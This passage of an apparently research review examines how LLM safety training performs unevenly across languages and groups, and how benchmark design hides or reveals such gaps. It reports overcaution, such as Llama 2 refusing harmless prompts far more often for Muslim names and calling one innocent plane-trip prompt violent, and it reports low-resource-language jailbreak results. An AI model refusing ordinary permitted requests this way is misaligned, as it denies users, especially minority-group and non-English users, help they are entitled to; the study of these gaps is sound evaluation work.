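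Yoon and colleagues choose the second explanation for Qwen3, arguing that its safeguards engage less outside English. The Korean results fit this explanation, with a Safety Cost 14 points lower than in English and an unsafe-answer rate of 10.2%, compared with 6.7% in English. But in Thai, the Safety Cost was 12 points lower than in English with the same unsafe-answer rate, which doesn't fit the explanation and looks like a better result for Thai speakers. In Arabic, the Safety Cost was 13 points lower, and the model gave only one more unsafe answer than in English out of 315. So most of Qwen3's lower Safety Cost outside English came with little measurable loss of safety, at least on MultiJail.

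The reversal may also depend on whether Qwen3 writes out its reasoning. The figures above are for the model without written reasoning. A more detailed table in the paper gives different figures, apparently with reasoning switched on. In that table, the average for languages other than English is only about 1 point below English, and Chinese is 6 points above it.

To check that removing refusals had not created these patterns, Yoon and colleagues trained two models from a version of Qwen3 8B without its developer's safety training. Both received the same 60,000 multilingual instructions. One then received 20,000 more of the same kind, and the other received 20,000 English safety examples. The Safety Cost was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. The researchers left out Korean because the small models wrote it too badly. For the same languages, the larger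 Qwen3 had Safety Costs of 57.4% and 47.9%, so English has the highest Safety Cost in this family under both methods.

This supports the method but conflicts with the paper's general claim that users of other languages consistently lose more helpfulness, because the replication found the largest loss in English. That is not surprising, since all the safety examples were in English. The extra 20,000 examples differed in both language and subject, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of safety training. Yoon and colleagues give no unsafe-answer rates for the two models, so the small loss in other languages may have come from weak protection.

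Across the four released models, 13 of the 20 non-English model-language pairs lost more helpfulness than English did. Ten of those 13 were from Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5. Llama 3.3 lost almost the same amount of helpfulness in English and other languages on average, although it was clearly less safe outside English. Safety training can therefore reduce helpfulness much more in some languages than in others, but which languages lose more depends on the model.

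Yoon and colleagues also write that most non-English languages suffer a "double penalty" of weaker protection and higher cost, but in their own figures this holds for 9 of the 20 combinations, some by very small margins. They measure protection by how far the safeguards reduce unsafe answers, so a language with fewer unsafe answers without safeguards can count as less protected. Thai in Qwen2.5 counts as less protected than English for this reason, although its final unsafe-answer rate was 3.2%, about half the English rate.

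### Unequal refusals about groups of people

Researchers call it a quality-of-service harm when a system works less well for some people than for others. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) attributes such harms to developers who optimise a system for the users they imagine.

Safety measures caused this problem even before chat assistants became common. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) steered GPT-2, an early language model, away from toxic text and measured its perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. One method raised perplexity 2.1-fold on harmless tweets in mainstream English, but 4.3-fold on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, in which people had too often labelled African American English and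 mentions of minorities as toxic.

When Meta tested its Llama 2 model on ToxiGen, the model gave no toxic answers. In *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*, Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues (2024) turned the stereotypes in that benchmark into harmless unfinished sentences, such as one about a person getting into a plane. They inserted names typical of different groups and labelled more than 21,000 completions by hand, including some from the older Llama 1. Llama 2 almost never gave a harmful answer, whatever the name, but it refused far more often when the name was Muslim.

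| Llama 2 model | Refusals, Muslim names | Refusals, White American names |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 22% | 2% |
| 13B | 27% | 4% |
| 70B | 40% | 26% |

The gap is smaller in the largest model, but only because that model refused more often for both groups. Some refusals were themselves insulting. When the prompt had "Mohammed" getting into the plane, the model refused on the grounds that it should not refer to violence, although the prompt mentioned none. When the name was "John", the model wrote that he flew to Hawaii. An automatic toxicity detector rated every answer non-toxic because the refusals were so polite.

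Llama 3.1 8B shows a similar pattern to the long-outdated Llama 2. Al Hasan and Biswas found that it often refused harmless prompts about Jews, the group with the highest refusal rate. Latinos came next at 11.5%, compared with 8.6% overall. Yet the model gave unsafe answers to at most 0.2% of hateful prompts about any group. Models that take images can behave this way too. In *VISTA* (2026), Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% of questions about photographs of Asian people and 49.1% of those about Middle Eastern people. Four of the six models tested refused so rarely that no sizeable gap was possible.

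These refusals can obstruct work that is meant to reduce harm. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to rewrite hateful posts without the hate. Depending on the model and the dataset, between about 3% and 32% of the answers were refusals or contained unwanted moralising, which they also counted as refusal. For each category $c$ of target, they divided its share of the refusals by its share of the posts. This equals the refusal rate for that category divided by the overall rate:

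$$R_c=\frac{N_c^{\text{refused}}/N^{\text{refused}}}{N_c/N}=\frac{N_c^{\text{refused}}/N_c}{N^{\text{refused}}/N}$$

The average ratio was 1.63 for posts about nationality, 1.49 for religion and 0.81 for gender and sex. So the models refused to clean up posts about nationality about twice as often as posts about gender and sex. The models also refused more often when a post was more toxic, and the ratio doesn't adjust for toxicity, so some of this gap may be due to the posts themselves.

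Im and colleagues' result is ambiguous in the same way as the Qwen3 study's. GPT-4o mini refused only 0.44% of the Chinese posts, but the researchers suspect that models refuse less because they are less sensitive to hate in Chinese, not because they are better at the task.

A model can protect a group of people well against harmful requests and still refuse many harmless prompts that mention them. Khorramrouz and Levy found that models refused harmful requests most often when the targets were Jews or Muslims. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 also refused many harmless prompts that mentioned these groups. A lower threshold for refusing any prompt that mentions them would explain both findings. Lowering the threshold for other groups to equalise protection would spread the over-refusal to those groups too.

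### Are extra refusals an acceptable price?

One argument for accepting extra refusals is that a needless refusal usually wastes a few minutes, whereas an unsafe answer may help someone hurt another person. How many refusals this justifies depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose that 1% of sensitive-sounding requests in subgroup B of the invented example are harmful. Among 10,000 such requests, the training prevents 41 unsafe answers and adds about 3,300 needless refusals, or 80 for each unsafe answer prevented. If 10% are harmful, it adds only about 7 for each. Eighty needless refusals may be acceptable to prevent help with a bomb, but too many to prevent an insult that the user could easily have written alone.

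But some needless refusals do more than waste time. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) studied people who had turned to language models for mental health support, often because they distrusted professional care or could not get it. A refusal that sends them back to a professional may leave them without any support. Xu and colleagues argue that speakers of African American English may have to change how they write to get good answers, or may stop using the system.

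Who benefits also matters. When the subgroup is a language, its speakers face the extra refusals, but the unsafe answers prevented could have harmed people anywhere, so the burden is harder to justify to them. When the subgroup is the people whom requests attack, its members gain protection from abuse, but they may also find that the model won't discuss their own religion or history. They might reasonably accept some extra refusals, though it would be better to ask them than to assume it.

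Al Hasan and Biswas think neither cautious nor permissive models are better everywhere. Cautious ones reduce harm in sensitive settings but frustrate users, while permissive ones need other safeguards. Yoon and colleagues reject the need to choose between caution and permissiveness, arguing that much of the Safety Cost is avoidable damage from training methods designed around English.

Results from training suggest they are partly right. With MSafeTemp training, Neuwinger and colleagues made Apertus safer and reduced its over-refusal, so a safer model need not refuse more harmless requests. But the extra refusals are not always easy to avoid. In *OPIUM* (2026), a simple way of strengthening refusals in Qwen2.5 7B cut its unsafe-answer rate from 32.5% to 14.1%, but also cut the share of harmless prompts it answered in full from 56.3% to 38.4%. A more careful method raised full answers to 61.3%,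 but lowered the unsafe-answer rate only to 27.5%.

Extra refusals are therefore easiest to defend as a temporary measure against severe harms, when the model cannot yet tell harmful requests from harmless ones within a subgroup. The case for them weakens once better training can help the model tell the two apart. It is weakest for refusals like those "Mohammed" received, because they protected nobody.

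## How test design hides or reveals gaps

Llama 2's insulting refusals passed an automatic check because the check measured only toxic language. A test that measures the right behaviour can still miss a gap, depending on how its designers choose the prompts, judge the answers and combine the results.

### Averages

A benchmark's average mostly reflects its largest subgroups. Suppose a model answers 1% of harmful requests unsafely in the languages that supply 98% of the prompts, and 40% in the language that supplies the other 2%. The average unsafe-answer rate is

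$$0.98\times1\%+0.02\times40\%\approx1.8\%$$

The model would give about 18 unsafe answers to 1,000 prompts, 8 of them to the 20 prompts in the smaller subgroup. If training then cut the larger subgroup's unsafe rate to 0.5% but raised the smaller one's to 50%, the average would still fall, from about 1.8% to about 1.5%.

Weighting the two subgroups equally gives an average of 20.5%, which is at least high enough to reveal a problem. But choosing any weighting involves a judgment about which failures matter, most clearly when one score covers both harmful and harmless prompts. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) points out that the kind of model that does well then depends on the mix of prompts. For example, a permissive model might answer 20% of harmful requests unsafely and refuse 2% of harmless ones, while a cautious model has rates of 5% and 15%. If 90% of the prompts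 are harmless, the permissive model handles 96% of them correctly and the cautious one 86%. If 90% are harmful, the figures are 82% and 94%.

*Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports a gap that a pooled score would hide. One of the two small open models tested refused unsafe prompts about equally often in all 12 languages, but it refused 6.4% of XSTest's safe prompts in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages.

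Averaging over models can also exaggerate a gap. If 29 of 30 models give unsafe answers 2% of the time in both English and Thai, and the other does so 2% of the time in English and 62% in Thai, the average rate for Thai is twice the average for English. *Lumen-bench* (2026), which tests models with access to tools, therefore compares each of 30 models with its own results in English. The typical model did worse than in English for some combinations of language and instructions but not for others. Under one set of instructions, many models had no violations, which left little room for a gap.

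### Combinations of features

Reporting results by subgroup can reveal gaps only between the subgroups reported. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a classifier that gives a positive label to black men and white women but to nobody else. Half of men and half of women get the label, as do half of black people and half of white people, so the results look equal by gender and by race even though no black woman gets it. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering.

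A safety test can have the same problem. In this invented test, users write in English or Hausa, and the model either has tools or can only chat. The table gives the number of unsafe answers.

| | English | Hausa | Both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 441 of 8,100 (5.4%) | 9 of 900 (1%) | 450 of 9,000 (5%) |
| With tools | 9 of 900 (1%) | 41 of 100 (41%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |
| Both formats | 450 of 9,000 (5%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 500 of 10,000 (5%) |

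The rates are equal across languages and across formats. Only the full table, which breaks the results down by both, shows that the model is very unsafe when a Hausa speaker uses it with tools.

Checking every combination of features soon becomes impractical, since 20 yes-or-no features define over a million combinations. We also cannot demand equal results for every conceivable subgroup, because the cases an imperfect classifier gets wrong are themselves a subgroup. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a simple rule can define, such as combinations of listed features. They prove that finding unfair treatment among such groups is computationally hard in the worst case, but in their experiments ordinary machine-learning methods found it in real data.

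Their measure also multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population. The Hausa users with tools are 36 points above the average but make up only 1% of the prompts, so their product is 0.36 points. An auditor would need a very strict threshold to notice them. This weighting makes statistical sense because small groups give noisy results, but it also makes the guarantee weakest for small minorities.

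A related guarantee, multicalibration, applies to programs that predict a probability, such as a filter that estimates how likely a prompt is to be harmful. A filter is calibrated if about 30% of the prompts it scores at 30% are harmful, and likewise for every other score. It is multicalibrated if this holds approximately within every group in some large collection, whose groups may overlap. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proves that an efficient method can achieve multicalibration for any collection of large groups.

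With such a filter, a score of 30% would mean the same for Hausa speakers with tools as for everyone else, provided their group was in the collection and large enough. But the filter might still be less useful to them. If 10% of their prompts are harmful, a filter that gives all their prompts a score of 10% is perfectly calibrated for the group but doesn't separate the harmful ones from the harmless ones.

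### How many prompts a gap needs

The number of prompts needed in each subgroup to tell a rate of $p_1$ from a rate of $p_2$ is roughly

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Telling a 5% rate from an 8% rate takes about 1,050 prompts per subgroup. This assumes a 5% risk of a false alarm (z = 1.96) and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (z = 0.84).

Many tests are much smaller. With MultiJail's 315 prompts per language, a test can distinguish a rate of 5% from one of about 11%. With 100 prompts, the higher rate would have to be about 17%. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise by government AI institutes that used 100 prompts per language for three of its five kinds of harm. Lemofouet and colleagues, who tested their Hausa training on 500 harmful and 200 harmless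 prompts, advise caution about small differences between training methods.

Successful training often makes a gap harder to measure. Distinguishing a 20% failure rate from a 40% failure rate takes about 80 prompts per subgroup, but distinguishing 2% from 8% takes about 200.

Translating the same prompts into each language can help because researchers can then compare the answers prompt by prompt, but a few prompts may still decide the result. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) examines how refusals depend on which part of a prompt is in another language. In one Spanish comparison of 130 requests, the effect was 4.6 points, but outcomes differed on only eight requests, seven in one direction and one in the other, a split that chance could explain (p = 0.07).

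Picking out the worst subgroup can also exaggerate the gap. Suppose a model's true unsafe-answer rate is 5% in all of 44 languages, and a researcher tests each with 100 prompts. By chance, the worst language will typically score about 10%. If the researcher then trains the model on that language and tests it again with new prompts, the rate will probably fall by about half, even if the training did nothing. Researchers therefore need to confirm the worst group's rate with new prompts before training starts.

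### When the judge makes more mistakes in one language

Suppose the true unsafe-answer rate is $p$, and a judge catches a share $s$ of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the safe ones. The measured rate is

$$p_{\text{measured}}=s\,p+f\,(1-p)$$

If the true rates of unsafe answers are 10% in English and 15% in Hausa, and the judge catches 95% of unsafe answers in English but only 60% in Hausa, the measured rates are 9.5% and 9.0%, assuming no false alarms. The true gap of 5 points becomes a half-point gap in the other direction. False alarms matter more as models become safer. If the true rate is 1%, and the judge catches 95% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones, about two-thirds of the answers it flags are safe.

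Automatic tools can perform very differently across languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that four trained detectors missed between 1% and 77% of implicit hate across eleven languages, with the worst results in Arabic and romanised Hindi.

The choice of scorer can determine whether a test shows a problem at all. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tested 50 harmful requests in low-resource languages on each of three models. The unsafe-answer rate was 96.0%, 62.7% or 2.7%, depending on which of three scorers was used. The highest figure came from a scorer that looked for typical refusal phrases. Many answers contained no refusal because the model had only translated the request back into English, as happened in 31 of the 50 answers reviewed from one model.

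People also disagree about which answers are harmful. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), one annotator marked 161 answers as harmful and another marked 103, while the automatic judge marked 163. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) measured how a model's bias score changes when the prompt mentions a group, such as women or black people. Two judge models agreed on the direction of the change in 32 of 40 cases.

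Vij and colleagues had people check the judge's labels in ten languages and used the human label wherever the two differed. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the largest disagreements were in Japanese and Telugu. Japanese has plenty of training text, so the disagreement isn't confined to low-resource languages.

In several languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, the models in this exercise sometimes gave a warning followed by partial harmful instructions. If training teaches a model to add such warnings, and the judge mistakes these answers for refusals, the measured rate of harmful answers falls while users still get the harmful text. So people need to check a sample of labels in every language both before and after training.

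### Separating the causes of an unsafe answer

An unsafe answer in Swahili may mean that the model is unsafe in general, that the request is hard to handle in any language, that models do worse in Swahili, or that the Swahili version of that prompt is flawed. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses item response theory to try to separate these causes. This method from educational testing estimates candidates' ability and questions' difficulty together.

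They tested 61 configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek on MultiJail's 315 prompts in ten languages. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times, which gave 1.9 million answers in all. The configurations are really 16 models with up to four settings for randomness, so they are far from independent. The probability of a safe answer from model $j$ to prompt $i$ in language $L$ is

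$$P(\text{safe})=\sigma\Big(\alpha_i\big[(\theta_j+\delta_{jL})-(\beta_i+\gamma_L+\tau_{iL})\big]\Big)$$

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\theta_j$ | how robust the model is in English |
| $\delta_{jL}$ | how much more or less robust this model is in language $L$ |
| $\beta_i$ | how hard the prompt is to answer safely in English |
| $\gamma_L$ | how much harder language $L$ makes prompts for every model |
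| $\tau_{iL}$ | how much harder this particular prompt is in language $L$ than the other terms predict |
| $\alpha_i$ | how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

The first bracket is the model's robustness and the second is the prompt's difficulty. The function $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ converts the difference into a probability, which is 50% when the two are equal. For English, $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are all zero.

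For a model with $\theta=2$ and a prompt with $\beta=0.5$ and $\alpha=2$, the probability of a safe answer in English is $\sigma(3)$, or 95%. If the model is weaker in Swahili ($\delta=-0.5$) and prompts are generally harder there ($\gamma=0.3$), the probability falls to 80%. If the Swahili version of this prompt is also unusually hard ($\tau=1$), it falls to 35%. An ordinary unsafe-answer rate would show the drop from 95% to 35% but not its causes.

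The answers alone aren't enough to estimate all these terms separately. For example, adding 0.2 to $\gamma$ for Swahili, and to every model's $\delta$ in Swahili, would leave every prediction the same. Zhang and colleagues therefore add assumptions, pulling most values of $\tau$ towards zero and treating 40 prompts as almost equally hard in every language. In simulations, their method of choosing these 40 prompts worked well when other languages made some prompts harder and just as many easier. But when half the prompts were harder and none were easier, it did worse than choosing at random.

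The most surprising result is that 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English. This also appears in the raw rates, so it doesn't depend on these assumptions. Twenty of the 22 were versions of five models, four from xAI's Grok family and one from DeepSeek. The Grok models gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. They seldom failed to understand the prompts, and correcting for those failures changed the rates by less than a percentage point. OpenAI's models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, so an average over all the models would mix opposite patterns.

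The estimates of $\tau$ also helped find faulty prompts. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$, but bad translations caused some of the most extreme values. In the Bengali version of a request about hot-wiring a car, the translator turned "hot-wire" into "warm". Only 43% of answers to it counted as safe, though some of the others may have been harmless advice about warming up a car. Native speakers found noticeable faults in 11% of the translations they checked in three languages. A language model also rated 45 of the 315 English originals as mostly harmless. Miao and colleagues also used MultiJail, as did Yoon and colleagues, so small gaps between languages in their results deserve some caution.

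The method predicted best in new languages. It distinguished safe from unsafe answers in a language left out of the fitting with an AUC of 0.875, while average rates for each language did no better than guessing. But for a new family of models, a simple table of how often each prompt had failed in each language predicted slightly better than the method.

Zhang and colleagues also found that models that refuse one kind of harm tend to refuse others, and inferred that refusals share a mechanism. The correlation doesn't establish this, because a developer who works hard on safety probably trains against many kinds of harm, which would produce the same pattern even if the mechanisms were separate.

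### Local risks and answers that miss the point

Statistical correction cannot reveal a risk that a benchmark doesn't test. For example, prompts translated from English are unlikely to mention fraud involving *jeonse*, a South Korean system in which tenants pay a large deposit instead of monthly rent. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has 450 adversarial prompts for each of ten countries, and half of the categories of harm are specific to the country. Language models drafted the prompts, and native speakers chose among the underlying requests.

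On average, ten leading models gave unsafe answers to 34.5% of the prompts for the United States and 57.0% of those for the United Arab Emirates. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rates were 30.4% for the United States and 78.4% for the United Arab Emirates. Grok 4.20 gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the prompts for the United States and between 21% and 48% of those for the other countries. This is the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues found in earlier Grok models. The two studies used different model versions and prompts, so neither pattern establishes a fixed trait of the Grok family.

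The gaps between countries in XL-SafetyBench are also hard to interpret, because each country has its own prompts and some sets may be harder than others. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) has a similar problem, because the Chinese and English versions of its test differ in their scenarios as well as their language. GPT-5.4's unsafe rate was 18.1% in Chinese and 43.1% in English, while Gemini 3.1's was 52.5% in Chinese and 38.8% in English. Language may not be the only reason for these differences.

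Choi and colleagues counted irrelevant or incoherent answers separately from refusals, and found very few such answers from the leading models. Among 27 models built for particular countries, those with lower unsafe-answer rates tended to give more irrelevant answers (r = −0.81). Part of this correlation is automatic, since one answer can't be both unsafe and irrelevant. But of the seven country-specific models with unsafe-answer rates below 35%, four gave more irrelevant answers than proper refusals. They call this pattern comprehension-masked safety.

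*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* warns against relying on one possible fix, which is to count only prompts that the model understood. Language affects which prompts a model understands, so the remaining prompts are no longer comparable. In that study, the restriction lowered the estimated effect from 5.3 points to 4.6 for Spanish and raised it from 5.3 to 6.0 for Chinese. Discarding broken answers has the same drawback. Neuwinger and colleagues note that Apertus 70B got stuck in repetition on most Amharic prompts, so its Amharic rate of 9.0% comes from an unrepresentative minority of answers.

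It is better to keep every prompt and report the shares of unsafe answers, refusals and failures to understand side by side. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports a comprehension rate for this reason. But better understanding does not always mean more harm. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), understanding and harm rose together in six open models but tended to move in opposite directions in closed ones.

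The format of a question can matter as much as its language. Choi and colleagues also tested whether models detect cultural taboos, such as throwing away bread in Türkiye. The leading models detected the taboo in 83.2% of short, direct questions but only 49.9% of longer requests that mentioned it in passing.

### What published results leave out

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* observes that most published safety evaluations give a single score for each system, sometimes with a table for the largest languages. It recommends making the gap the main result and reporting both missed harm and wrongly flagged harmless text for each variety of a language. More detailed tests may still leave out information that users need. For example, Vij and colleagues tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 but published the results under the names Model A and Model B.

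A benchmark can also lack the data needed for a useful table. Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* and argue that current tools often miss linguistic variation and culturally specific harm.

An English safety score is a poor substitute for these missing results because some models are safer in English and others in translation. In *AfriGuard* (2026), models with better English safety scores often had larger gaps between English and African languages.

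### A test for real narrowing

A better test of targeted safety training could start with ten languages in which a model is less safe than in English. Researchers would pick five at random for training and leave out the other five. If they picked by hand, they might leave out languages that the model already knows well.

They would then test the model in English and all ten languages, using one format that resembles the training data and a new one, such as tasks with tools, written by people who had not seen that data. Every harmful prompt would have a matching benign one, and the model would answer the whole set before and after training. The table shows invented results, in per cent, for three kinds of training.

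| | Before | Training P | Training Q | Training R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful requests answered unsafely** | | | | |
| English, familiar format | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| English, new format | 8 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Trained languages, familiar format | 20 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Trained languages, new format | 24 | 22 | 9 | 6 |
| Held-out languages, familiar format | 20 | 18 | 8 | 6 |
| Held-out languages, new format | 24 | 24 | 11 | 7 |
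| **Benign twins refused** | | | | |
| English | 4 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Held-out languages | 4 | 4 | 6 | 35 |

An ordinary benchmark would cover only English and the trained languages, in the familiar format. On that benchmark, all three kinds of training look equally good because each cuts the gap from 15 points to 2.

Training P mostly raises the benchmark score. It barely helps the trained languages in the new format or the held-out languages in the familiar one. It has no effect on the held-out languages in the new format, where the gap with English stays at 16 points.

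Training Q narrows the gap, whether measured as a difference or a ratio. In the held-out languages with the new format, the unsafe-answer rate falls from 24% to 11%, while the rate in English falls from 8% to 5%. The difference shrinks from 16 percentage points to 6, and the ratio falls from 3 to 2.2.

Training R does even better on harmful requests because it makes the model refuse too readily in the held-out languages. The model now refuses 35% of harmless requests in those languages, compared with 8% in English, a gap that is visible only when the test includes the benign twins.

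Measuring a change in a gap takes more prompts than measuring a single gap, because four rates contribute random error instead of two. To have an 80% chance of detecting Q's 10-point narrowing, researchers would need about 315 separate prompts for each of the four rates. A 5-point narrowing would take about four times as many.

The number of held-out languages also matters. Thousands of prompts in one held-out language show only that the training reached that language. If the training did nothing and each language's rate were equally likely to rise or fall by chance, the probability that all five held-out languages would improve is 1 in 32.

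Researchers should also choose the measure and the comparisons in advance, and keep the held-out prompts hidden from the developer. Otherwise the developer could keep adjusting the training until it fit the held-out prompts too.

Neuwinger and colleagues' experiment comes closest to this design, with unseen languages, benign twins and results from before and after training. But its training and test prompts came from the same kind of template, so it doesn't show whether the gains would carry over to a new format.
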